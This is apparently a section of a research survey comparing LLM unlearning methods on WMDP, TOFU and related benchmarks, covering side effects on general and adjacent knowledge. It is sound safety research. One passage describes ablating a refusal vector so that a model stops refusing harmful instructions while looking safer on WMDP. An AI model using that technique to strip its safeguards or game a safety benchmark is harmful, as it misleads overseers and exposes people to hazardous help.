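The experiments used the WMDP forget texts and Wikipedia retain text. The researchers then tested the unlearned models on unrelated tasks and compared the concept vectors with random ones. These are the results for addition, in per cent.

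| Behaviour | Model | Before unlearning | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the true answer (TruthfulQA) | Zephyr-7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Labels negative film reviews positive | Zephyr-7B | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| | Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 5.6 | 32.5 |
| Refuses harmless instructions | Zephyr-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
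| Names a capital, given only the country | Zephyr-7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 |

The concept vectors were about as effective as the random ones at making the models forget. In all eight cases, the WMDP average fell from between 54 and 59 per cent to between 25 and 32 per cent. This is a much broader test than the original switch from CUT to RMU, and it supports the same conclusion that forgetting does not depend on a particular direction, though the direction does have a large effect on the model's other behaviour.

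The changes in sentiment and refusal are too large to be measurement error. The evidence on truthfulness is a little weaker. The researchers used half of TruthfulQA's open-ended questions to find the truth vector, and the multiple-choice test uses the same questions, so some of them may have helped to build the vector. On the held-out open-ended questions, the average gain was 12.7 points for Mistral but only 5.3 for Zephyr, where a random vector produced a gain of 2.0.

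General tests can miss these side effects. After training with the refusal vector, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8 to 100 per cent, but its score on MMLU, which gives it no chance to refuse, fell only from 63.8 to 62.5. The refusal count is crude because it relies on matching stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", but that can hardly explain such a large rise.

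Some of the effects also spread further than Dang and colleagues suggest. The vector for naming capitals cut Zephyr's score for supplying antonyms from 6.1 to 0.0 per cent, though they write that it left unrelated tasks unaffected. A vector for turning verbs into the past tense cut the model's score for naming capitals from 24.6 to 2.1. Stronger effects on reasoning also came with worse results elsewhere. On a test of school mathematics, a vector taken from prompts with five worked examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 10.1 to 47.2 per cent without any examples in the prompt. But its MMLU score fell from 71.8 to 58.7, and its WMDP score fell only to 41.6.

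Random vectors are not always harmless either. In one run, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93 per cent of the positive film reviews. In high dimensions, a random vector is very unlikely to line up with any given concept. Dang and colleagues prove that, for a vector with 4,096 entries, the chance of a cosine similarity above 0.1 is at most about 2.5 in a billion. This bound assumes that every direction is equally likely, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave normally when the vector affects how it processes other text.

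That leak probably causes all these side effects. Adding a concept vector to the original model's activations, with no further training, also changed its truthfulness but didn't make it selectively forget WMDP. Training must therefore teach the updated layers to add the vector mainly on text that resembles the forget set. The retain loss protects Wikipedia articles, but film reviews and chat instructions are different enough that the layers probably still add part of the vector to them.

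A developer could use this. *Beyond forgetting* describes earlier work by Shen and colleagues, who direct the activations towards those for questions about invented people or things, so that the model replies coherently without answering. The paper also mentions ReVa, a version of RMU that uses a refusal vector.

The same technique could remove a safeguard. When Dang and colleagues used ablation with the refusal vector on Llama-3-8B, the model's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent. Its WMDP score also fell, from 58.7 to 38.4, so the model would have looked safer on that benchmark alone.

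## How much general ability does each loss cost?

Most papers measure the loss of general ability with MMLU, but a multiple-choice test can miss serious side effects, as it did with the refusal vector. Fan and colleagues therefore tested twelve unlearning methods on the same model and task, using both multiple-choice questions and written answers.

### The design of the twelve-method study

They sort the methods into three families.

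| What the loss does | Methods |
|---|---|
| Lowers the likelihood of the forget texts | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Moves the activations | RMU, representation rerouting, RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Trains a replacement answer | DPO with refusals, IDK+AP, ELM |

Four of these methods extend NPO or RMU to make the forgetting last. NPO+SAM optimises for weights where small changes have little effect on the forget loss. NPO+IRM adds a penalty computed on a second dataset. RMU+LAT trains the model against deliberate disturbances of its activations, and TAR simulates an attacker's retraining during unlearning.

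The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget set was plain text on biosecurity from WMDP, and the retain set was general Wikipedia text. Training lasted 125 steps, with four texts per step. Fan and colleagues searched learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and retain weights from 1 to 5. Refusal training requires questions, so for the refusal methods they had GPT-4o rewrite the forget texts as questions and answers.

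The general ability scores come from five tests. MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA (mathematics problems) are multiple-choice, while IFEval and GSM8K require the model to write its answers. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that the model has to work through to a final number. None of the five covers programming.

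The measures of forgetting were accuracy on the WMDP questions and an "entailment score". The entailment score is the share of written replies from which the correct answer follows, as judged by a separate model trained to tell whether one statement follows from another. It should be low after unlearning.

Fan and colleagues call this open question answering, but the prompt still lists the four options and includes two solved examples that show the model how to reply, in the form "C. tiger". The score treats gibberish the same as a coherent wrong answer, because neither implies the correct answer. A loss that destroys the model's ability to write therefore gets an excellent score for forgetting.

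### NPO and RMU on the same task

NPO and RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 28 and 27 per cent, both close to chance, but the models' written replies differed much more. On one question about RNA viruses, both unlearned models chose the same wrong option. When they had to write the answer, neither gave a useful reply. The NPO model repeated the fragment "@nate" over and over, while the RMU model used English words, writing "it is not the way it is added by someone".

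The difference carried over to unrelated tasks. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU had similar average scores on the three multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse on IFEval and GSM8K. They conclude that NPO "over-forgets", meaning it damages the model's ability to write as well as its knowledge of the subject.

Although the averages are similar, the NPO model scored 46 per cent on MMLU and the RMU model 60. MMLU is one of three tests in the average, so this 14-point gap changes the average by less than 5 points. Yuan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both measured about 64 per cent for this model before unlearning, which suggests that NPO lowered its MMLU score by about 18 points and RMU by about 4. MMLU did detect serious damage from NPO, so the study's warning about multiple-choice tests applies less to MMLU under NPO than the averages suggest. The paper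 that introduced SimNPO also reported large drops on MMLU after unlearning WMDP with either NPO or SimNPO.

Losing biology alone could not lower the MMLU score by 18 points. The test has 57 subjects, of which about ten concern biology or medicine. If every subject counts equally and all ten of these fell from 65 per cent to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, the average would fall by 10 × 40 / 57, or 7 points. The model must therefore also have got worse at other subjects, such as history, law or physics.

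### How MMLU can stay level while writing fails

Multiple-choice tests usually take the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, regardless of the logits of all other tokens. Suppose the right answer is A, and unlearning changes the logits as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | Best other token | Multiple-choice answer | First token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
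| Before | 20 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 12 | A | A |
| After | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 12 | A | The other token |

The model is marked correct both before and after unlearning. Unlearning lowers the probability it gives "A" from about 97 per cent to about 0.005 per cent, so when left to write freely, it will almost certainly begin with something else.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the logits on the WMDP questions. NPO pushed the logits of all four answer letters close to zero and made them nearly equal, while a few meaningless tokens had much higher logits than any token in the original model. RMU kept the spread of the letters' logits about the same but changed their order. Both changes lower WMDP accuracy, but only NPO's removes the letters from the model's likely replies. These measurements come from questions that the model was supposed to fail, so they explain how each loss makes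 the model forget. The evidence that ordinary writing also suffers comes from IFEval and GSM8K.

Written tests are also more sensitive to damage because their answers are longer. A multiple-choice answer depends on one comparison, but a worked solution can fail at any token. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and a single bad one ruins it. If the chance of a bad token is 0.1 per cent at each token, the model completes 82 per cent of its solutions. If unlearning raises that chance to 1 per cent, it completes only 13 per cent. Real models sometimes recover from a bad token, so the effect will usually be smaller.

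NPO's weakness in writing also showed in *Unlearning That Lasts*, where its replies to ordinary requests usually lost to the original model's.

### What the refusal methods cost

The refusal methods reduced WMDP accuracy the least, which is probably one reason few people use them for this task. WMDP's four answer options don't include a refusal, so a model that has learned to refuse may still rank the right letter highest. The three refusal methods differed much more in their entailment scores than in their accuracy, and DPO had the best entailment score.

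MMLU also understates how well DPO preserves general ability. DPO did not score clearly better on MMLU than the losses that lower likelihood, but its IFEval and GSM8K scores stayed close to the original model's. On MMLU alone, DPO and NPO appear to do about the same harm, though the DPO model is much better than the NPO model at following instructions and solving problems.

However, neither of those written tests measures factual recall. A GSM8K problem supplies all its numbers, and IFEval checks the form of a reply, so a model that has started to refuse factual questions could do well on both. DPO caused this kind of refusal in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy collapsed on TriviaQA but hardly changed on the multiple-choice MMLU. A fair test of refusal training should therefore include short factual questions without answer options.

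IDK+AP kept far more utility than DPO in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, but markedly less in the twelve-method study. Fan and colleagues attribute the lower utility to IDK+AP's log-likelihood loss, which keeps raising the probability of a refusal, whereas DPO's effect can fade early in training. When they trained with DPO for a few epochs before switching to IDK+AP, the model forgot effectively and kept more of its utility.

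The retain data may also matter. The answer preservation term in IDK+AP needs retain questions. Yuan and colleagues could use questions about other people, but Wikipedia articles contain no questions, so the term may have done little to protect question answering on WMDP.

### How far the family ranking can be trusted

Fan and colleagues averaged the multiple-choice and written scores and considered forgetting and general ability together. On this basis, the activation methods generally ranked first, the refusal methods second and the methods that lower likelihood third. The best methods in each group were RMU, DPO and SimNPO, respectively. On forgetting alone, the methods that lower likelihood generally did best on both the multiple-choice and written measures, but part of that lead comes from broken replies, as NPO's logits show.

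Losses in the same family can reduce general ability by different amounts. TAR belongs to the same family as RMU and resists retraining, but it did much worse on the written tests. NPO+IRM is hard to judge on mathematics because its added penalty was computed on GSM8K, which is also one of the two written tests.

SimNPO's settings also call for some caution. Fan and colleagues searched values of β from 0.01 to 0.1 for both NPO and SimNPO, while SimNPO's designers had searched 1.5 to 5.5 on TOFU. SimNPO divides β by the length of the text, so at β = 0.1 the weight on its gradient falls very slowly as the text becomes less likely, which makes it close to gradient ascent. If the average log-probability per token falls from −2 to −10, the weight (leaving out the constant factor for length) falls only from 0.90 to 0.54.

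A small β may have been necessary, though. With β = 2.5, the weight on a text with an average log-probability of −2 would be about 0.01 from the first step, and the model might not forget the text at all. SimNPO's weight shrinks as a text becomes less probable. This was designed for answers that a model has memorised, and it is poorly suited to a scientific paper that the model predicts only moderately well.

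### Results from other models and tasks

The table below lists these results alongside others. Only rows from the same study, model and task are comparable. Arrows point from the score before unlearning to the score after it.

| Study | Model and task | Loss | Forgetting | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WMDP biology | NPO | Accuracy 28% | MMLU 46% |
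| | | RMU | Accuracy 27% | MMLU 60% |
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology and cybersecurity | Random vector added | Accuracy 54.4 → 25.6% | MMLU 58.4 → 55.9% |
| | | Truth vector removed | Accuracy 54.4 → 32.9% | MMLU 58.4 → 52.0% |
| | Mistral-7B, same task | Random vector added | Accuracy 55.7 → 25.5% | MMLU 59.6 → 53.6% |
| | | Truth vector removed | Accuracy 55.7 → 29.7% | MMLU 59.6 → 50.2% |
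| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 20 real people | DPO with refusals | About equal to IDK+AP | MMLU 64 → 62%, TriviaQA 51 → 9% |
| | | IDK+AP | About equal to DPO | MMLU 64 → 62%, TriviaQA 51 → 34% |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, 10% of TOFU | Gradient difference | Recall score 0.36 | TOFU utility 0.47 |
| | | NPO | Recall score 0.30 | TOFU utility 0.30 |
| | | SimNPO | Recall score 0.53 | TOFU utility 0.59 |
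| | | RMU | Recall score 0.28 | TOFU utility 0.57 |
| | | UNDIAL | Recall score 0.51 | TOFU utility 0.57 |
| | | JensUn | Recall score 0.71 | TOFU utility 0.58 |

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues either add a vector to the original activation or remove one from it. Addition gave the better balance between unlearning and general ability. Removing the truth direction lowered both models' MMLU scores more and left more of the hazardous knowledge in place. The effect of addition also varied by model, with a random vector lowering MMLU by 2.5 points for Zephyr and 6 for Mistral.

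Differences of a point or two mean little in these experiments. In a separate test with sentiment vectors, adding a random vector to Mistral again gave a WMDP score of 25.5 per cent, but an MMLU score of 55.9 instead of 53.6. Other abilities can survive when MMLU falls. The random vector changed neither model's scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by more than a point.

In the rows from Yin and colleagues, the recall score averages four measures of how well the model still reproduces the answers it was meant to forget, so lower is better. SimNPO, UNDIAL and JensUn kept high utility, but the model also retained much more of what it was supposed to forget. Several NPO variants show the same trade-off between utility and forgetting. SAMNPO, which adds sharpness-aware training, had a utility of 0.60 and a recall score of 0.76, while RNANPO, which adds noise to the activations, had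 a utility of 0.32 and a recall score of 0.28. A model that forgets little can easily keep high utility, so a small drop in general ability is good evidence for a loss only when it is compared with losses that produce similar forgetting.

RMU stands out in this group because it combined a low recall score with high utility. PDU, the entropy method that had also done badly in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, was at the other extreme, with a recall score of 0.02 and a utility of zero.

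### Why a field costs more to remove than a set of biographies

TOFU utility only partly measures general ability, since a third of its components concern the remaining invented authors. It can fall sharply while MMLU barely changes. The clearest evidence comes from Margin Calibration, an extra training stage that Yin and colleagues apply after unlearning. It keeps the original loss and adds a penalty when the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative is larger than in a retrained model. A KL term on general instructions limits the side effects.

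When the 1-billion-parameter model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, this extra stage lowered average utility from 0.27 to 0.11. Yin and colleagues used their own evaluation code here, which gives lower scores than the official code used for the table above. Utility rarely improved on the larger models, but at 3 and 8 billion parameters, MMLU stayed within 0.03 of its score before the extra stage for eleven of the fourteen methods. Smaller models were more fragile, and at 1 billion parameters MMLU fell towards chance for three methods.

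Part of the reason is how the model learned the material. Experimenters add TOFU's biographies in a short round of fine-tuning, and no other knowledge depends on them. The model can forget which genre Carmen Montenegro wrote in without losing anything it needs to answer MMLU questions. It learned how viruses replicate during its original training, along with genetics, medicine and a good deal of chemistry. Removing its knowledge of viral replication is likely to affect its answers in all those subjects.

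TOFU and WMDP also require different amounts of forgetting. TOFU's ideal is a retrained model, which still writes fluent answers about authors, whereas success on WMDP means that accuracy falls to chance on questions that were not in the forget set. Unlearning for WMDP therefore has to extend from the training texts to the rest of the subject, and a loss strong enough to achieve this may affect other subjects too.

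The forget text can add to the problem for losses such as NPO. TOFU's answers are short and full of names and facts that occur nowhere else, whereas a scientific paper is mostly ordinary English and common technical words. Training NPO on such papers lowers the probability of ordinary words along with that of the hazardous facts. RMU also changes the activations of every token, but its retain loss directly holds activations on Wikipedia text in place, which may protect ordinary English better than a loss on the output does.

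On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, Fan and colleagues found that NPO left a score of 2.1 on the forget questions and 55.3 on the retain questions, while RMU left 24.4 and 59.6. The retain questions are about the same fictional world, so they don't measure general ability. Still, NPO removed nearly all the targeted knowledge with only modestly more damage than RMU, which it could not do on biosecurity. The heavy damage from NPO on WMDP therefore can't be a fixed property of the loss function.

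Utility also depends on how much the model has to forget. When Yin and colleagues tested fourteen methods on removing only two of TOFU's fictitious authors, all of them had utilities between 0.25 and 0.29, including PDU, which scored zero when removing 20. (The scores for two authors again appear to come from the researchers' own code.) The choice of loss may hardly affect utility when the request is very small.

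However, removing invented biographies can greatly reduce general ability. When gradient difference severely damaged the 8-billion-parameter model on the 10 per cent task, the model also failed on questions about real authors and the world, which were unrelated to the invented authors. Its replies shared almost no words with the right answers, with overlap scores of at most 0.09.

### Damage from repeated requests

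Removal requests arrive over time, so a deployed model may go through unlearning many times. If each request removed 3 per cent of the model's remaining ability, the loss would be tolerable once, but after ten requests the model would have lost 26 per cent of its original ability. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on TOFU, utility under NPO fell much faster than 3 per cent per request.

NPO's weight formula shows why it was harmful to take the latest unlearned model as the reference for each new request. Suppose the first request makes an answer in the second 10¹⁰ times less likely, because the two share names and phrases. With β = 0.1 and the original model as the reference, the ratio r is 10⁻¹⁰, so r^β is 0.1 and the weight is 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18. With the latest model as the reference, r and the weight both start at 1, so NPO trains at full strength against an answer that the model has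 already nearly forgotten.

Retain terms that compare the model with a frozen copy have a related weakness if the developer takes a new copy for each unlearning request. The retain term can tolerate a small drift at each request, and the next copy includes that drift, so the term then preserves the damage. If the frozen copy is always the original model, the term still penalises drift from earlier requests, which pushes the model back towards the original.

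Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to reduce the damage done by each request. They start from earlier findings that unlearning is harder when the model represents the forget and retain texts in similar ways. Their method, CLReg, adds a term that separates the two. It averages the activations over a text and rescales the result to length 1, which gives one vector per text. For a forget text with vector z_f, a second version of the same text (usually a paraphrase) with vector z_f⁺, and a retain text with vector z_r, the loss is

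$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}=-2\tau\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{z_f\cdot z_f^{+}-z_f\cdot z_r}{\tau}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs of forget and retain texts. The constant τ controls how quickly the loss fades as the texts separate. Suppose τ is 0.1, the two versions of the forget text have a similarity of 0.9, and the forget and retain texts have a similarity of 0.7. The loss is then about 0.025. If training reduces the second similarity to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.0005.

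CLReg works alongside an ordinary forget loss and retain loss. Tang and Khanna added it to gradient difference, UNDIAL, NPO, SimNPO and PDU, and tested it on text-only models with the three main benchmarks. They report that it greatly slowed the loss of utility over successive requests and preserved general ability. In the best case it reduced their measure of overlap between forget and retain representations by 88 per cent. This supports the idea that shared representations cause some of the damage, though CLReg might also help simply by adding another constraint on how the model changes.

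Repeated unlearning requests also damage models that handle both images and text. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, a method with a KL retain term, and NPO to two LLaVA models and a Qwen model. They made four successive requests covering 127 well-known entities, such as animals, buildings and films. With all four methods, both forgetting and answers about the entities that the models should have retained got worse as the requests accumulated.

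Gradient ascent's forgetting score on the first request fell from 0.38 to 0.01 after the later requests. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the quality of its refusal, so the drop could mean either that the model remembered the first group of entities again or that it had begun to write nonsense.

Li and colleagues argue that multimodal models face an additional problem because their image and language components have to stay matched. When they repeatedly applied unlearning to only one component, performance could still collapse. This part of the evidence does not apply to text-only models.

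Their remedy, LUMoE, leaves the original weights unchanged. For each unlearning request, it trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to refuse. A separate commercial model acts as a router, identifying the entity in each question and switching on the matching adapter. If there is no match, the original model answers. Successive requests therefore can't damage the original weights, and questions that the router correctly classifies as unrelated get the same answers as before. But the original model still holds all the knowledge, so the approach suits only a provider that keeps control of both the weights and the router.

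## What happens to harmless knowledge close to the forget set?

A model that has unlearned bioweapons material should still be able to explain how a vaccine works. The average MMLU score hardly reflects the loss of this adjacent knowledge, because most of the benchmark's 57 subjects have little to do with biology. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's scores in virology, college biology and computer security by 30 points each. If all subjects count equally, the average falls by only 90/57, or about 1.6 points.

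Peleg and colleagues showed the problem by sorting harmless questions by their distance from the forget set. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger disaster, using training data modelled on LKF, the historical-facts dataset from *Unlearning That Lasts*. The closest harmless questions are about the space shuttle itself, such as what year it first flew. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

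| Harmless questions about | Original model | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closely related topics | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 | 36.0 |
| More distant topics | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |

NPO lowered the model's general knowledge score by one point but its score on the shuttle by nearly two thirds. RMU and JensUn reduced the shuttle score to zero and changed little else. The closest group seems to contain only about 25 questions, so its scores are rough, but a fall from 44 to zero is too large to be chance. Much of the fall probably comes from the training data, where the word "Challenger" was a cue to forget.

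### TRIAGE: forget, adjacent and generic text

Ataee and Triantafillou built a test, TRIAGE (September 2026), that treats adjacent knowledge as a separate category. For WMDP, the forget texts cover hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the adjacent texts cover general bioscience and programming, and the generic texts come from Wikipedia. An adjacent text must not depend on information the developer wants removed, because damage to it would then be intended. No automatic check can confirm this, so a person has to judge it.

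TRIAGE looks inside the model as well as at its answers. For each parameter θ_i and each collection of texts C, it computes

$$F_i(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss. This is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information. It is large when a small change to the parameter would alter the loss on those texts a great deal, so it measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that parameter. Stacking the values for all the parameters gives a vector F. The shift on C is the length of the change in F, as a percentage of the original length:

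$$\Delta(C)=100\times\frac{\|F_{\text{before}}(C)-F_{\text{after}}(C)\|}{\|F_{\text{before}}(C)\|}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with sensitivities of (3, 4) before unlearning and (3, 3.5) afterwards. The original vector has length 5 and moves by 0.5, so the shift is 10 per cent.

Each unlearning run falls into one of four classes, based on the three shifts. A run is a "no-op" if every shift is below 1.5 per cent. It is "globally destructive" if the shift on generic text exceeds 1 per cent and is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts. The remaining runs are "partially localised" if the forget texts shifted more than the adjacent texts, and "collateral dominant" otherwise.

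Ataee and Triantafillou also measured accuracy, using WMDP questions for the forget set and MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security questions for adjacent knowledge. They report the relative drop, so a fall from 60 to 45 per cent counts as a 25 per cent drop. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. The last column gives the factor by which the model's perplexity on adjacent text rose.

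| Method | Shift: forget | Shift: adjacent | Shift: generic | Accuracy drop: forget | Accuracy drop: adjacent | Perplexity on adjacent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 48.4 | 27.9 | × 10² |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 49.2 | × 10⁵ |
| NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 29.4 | 16.4 | × 10³⁰ |
| SimNPO | 6.56 | 11.62 | 2.20 | 32.0 | 22.9 | × 10²⁹ |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 9.3 | 6.6 | × 10²⁸ |
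| Gradient difference | 2.81 | 4.69 | 11.40 | 55.1 | 59.0 | × 10⁷⁰ |
| GA | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 55.1 | 57.4 | × 10⁷⁰ |

RMU was the only one of the twelve methods classed as partially localised. Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO were collateral dominant, while GA, gradient difference and two methods not shown here were globally destructive. The other three methods hardly changed the model.

GA brought accuracy on the forget questions down to chance, so a drop of about 55 per cent is close to the most a method can achieve. RMU came near that limit and lost about half as much adjacent accuracy as GA. NPO had a smaller adjacent drop, 16.4 per cent, but it also forgot less. The ratio of adjacent drop to forget drop was 0.56 for NPO and 0.58 for RMU, so on these questions the two methods did about the same harm to adjacent knowledge for each point of forgetting. The ratio was higher for SimNPO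 and DPO, at about 0.7, and for Adaptive RMU, at 0.91. Adaptive RMU forgot only slightly more than RMU but did much more harm to adjacent knowledge, which suggests that the last few points of forgetting come with a large loss of adjacent accuracy.

The perplexity column shows a much larger difference between NPO and RMU. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the correct next token in a text. On ordinary biology and programming text, the NPO model gave the correct token a probability about 10³⁰ times lower than the original model did. It could hardly have written such text, yet it still answered most of the multiple-choice questions that the original model could. NPO's accuracy therefore understates its damage to adjacent knowledge, just as MMLU scores can stay level when a model loses its ability to write.

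### Why the internal and behavioural measures disagree

For each method, Ataee and Triantafillou subtracted the adjacent shift from the forget shift to get an internal gap, and did the same with the accuracy drops to get a behavioural gap. A positive gap means unlearning affected the target more than its neighbours. For Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO, the internal gap was negative and the behavioural gap was positive. Across all twelve methods, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.13.

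A developer cannot infer the behavioural gap from the internal one on this evidence, which is also too weak to show that the two are unrelated. With twelve methods, the correlation of −0.13 is compatible with true values from about −0.65 to 0.48, and leaving out RMU alone changes the estimate to about −0.53. All twelve points also come from one model and one benchmark.

The disagreement also doesn't establish which measure is right. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the model may have changed internally without any immediate effect on its answers, or that the questions may have missed real damage. NPO's perplexity supports the second possibility. However, the size of a shift is a poor guide to harm. GA shifted the adjacent texts about half as much as NPO did, but reduced adjacent accuracy by over three times as much. Sensitivity can change because knowledge is gone, suppressed or expressed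 differently. The two kinds of measure agreed on generic text, where the methods that caused large shifts also removed much of the model's general accuracy.

RMU's place in its class is also uncertain because the gap between its forget and adjacent shifts is small compared with the measurement error. The gap came entirely from cybersecurity, as the forget and adjacent shifts in biology were nearly equal, at 5.98 and 6.03 per cent. However, a separate check on biology gave 5.66 and 4.81 per cent.

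### The class depends on the model and the benchmark

RMU was partially localised on both Llama models in the study, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B. Adaptive RMU also fell into three different classes across the four models. Five other methods were consistent across all four. NPO, SimNPO and DPO were always collateral dominant, ATU never had a measurable effect, and SPUL was always destructive. Part of the variation between models may come from the settings, since Ataee and Triantafillou list one set per method. For RMU this includes a coefficient of 6.5, and a fixed coefficient can be too small for a model whose activations have larger norms.

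NPO's classification depended on the benchmark. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, it was partially localised, shifting Llama-3.1-8B's forget texts by 13.29 per cent and the adjacent texts by only 0.03 per cent. The experimenters had fine-tuned the model on the books just before unlearning, so NPO could act on the narrow changes from that fine-tuning, whereas hazardous and harmless biology probably depend on many of the same parameters.

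The adjacent texts also differ in how close they are to the forget texts. Ataee and Triantafillou compared which of the original model's parameters matter most for each kind of text. For the MUSE books, the adjacent texts shared more of these parameters with general English than with the forget texts, at least in one version of the comparison. A method can easily preserve knowledge of such texts, so NPO's good result on MUSE is weaker evidence of precision than the same result on WMDP would be.

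### Knowledge holes

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model can still explain a harmless subject coherently. Ko, Just and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025). They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set.

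To find holes in a model's harmless knowledge near the forget set, one study took keywords from each forget text and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If a forget text explains which substances to mix to make a bomb, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that overlapped with the forget set.

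They tested NPO, GA with a KL retain term, and LLMU on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 50 harmful examples on subjects such as drugs and weapons as the forget set. For RMU, they used the Zephyr-7B model released by RMU's designers, which had already unlearned WMDP. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer.

| Method | Adjacent questions: average mark | Adjacent replies marked 1 | MMLU |
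|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6% |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2% |
| GA with KL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4% |

None of the original models' replies to these questions got a mark of 1. NPO left the MMLU score unchanged but made nearly a third of the replies to adjacent questions useless. It still did much less harm than GA with KL, which was used on the same model and forget set. RMU's row is not comparable with the others because its model, forget set and questions were different.

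Ko and colleagues also looked for holes further from the forget set, in what they call latent knowledge. They trained another model with reinforcement learning to write questions, giving the highest reward for valid questions that made the unlearned model produce gibberish. They kept only questions that earned the maximum reward and removed near-duplicates. Between 82.3 and 98.7 per cent of the unlearned models' replies to these questions were marked 1.

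The highest figure, 98.7 per cent for RMU, is 74 of 75 questions. It does not estimate how often an ordinary user would meet a failure, because Ko and colleagues selected the questions on which the model failed. The search does show that such holes exist, since the original model averaged 7.7 on the same 75 questions. In one case, the RMU model could not coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. The questions found for RMU were also similar in meaning to the adjacent ones, which suggests that its holes lie mostly near the forget set. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of holes in models that handle images too.

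### Questions that touch both sides

Some questions belong to neither the forget set nor the retain set. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which could be used as a weapon, so it isn't obvious how a well-unlearned model should answer.

One experiment used many prompts that each combined a forget question with a retain question. It measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question survived in the unlearned model's reply. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, the score for NPO was 0.19 when the prompt contained only the retain question and 0.06 when it contained both. For GA with a KL retain term, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. On the Harry Potter questions and on RWKU, scores typically fell by a factor of two to three and a half.

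One example combined a question about Euler's theorem in number theory with one about cloning norovirus. When asked only about the theorem, the model trained with GA and KL scattered meaningless symbols through its reply, but a reader could still make out the answer. When asked both questions together, it gave nothing useful about the theorem.

The scores probably exaggerate the effect of unlearning. A model answering two questions may use fewer words on each, or phrase its answer differently, and either would lower the overlap. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on joined questions, which would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

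A single word associated with the forget set can make an unlearned model get harmless questions wrong. In their work on random perturbations, Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget texts. This changes neither the question nor the right answer. Compared with the original Zephyr-7B, accuracy was 19.0 per cent lower for RMU, 30.2 per cent lower for Adaptive RMU and 50.9 per cent lower for NPO with a KL retain term. The average reduction was 23.3 per cent for three methods that move activations, and 43.3 per cent for six versions of NPO, SimNPO and DPO.

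Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model and found the same fall for RMU but almost none for NPO. They replaced a wrong option with a random term from a list of words common in the forget texts. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent, a relative drop of 18.6 per cent. NPO's fell only from 57.5 to 56.8 per cent, and with a KL term it rose from 57.6 to 59.5. They suggest that NPO makes forget-set words unlikely, which helps the model rule out the wrong option.

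Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results for NPO. Dang and colleagues measured the drop from the original model's score, so their figures include any ability already lost through unlearning, while Hu and colleagues compared the same unlearned model with and without the inserted words. "SARS-CoV-2" may also disturb a model more than a typical term from the list does, and the strength of the unlearning may have differed. RMU's weakness is better established, because both groups measured a drop of almost the same size.

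### Adding noise to the retain loss

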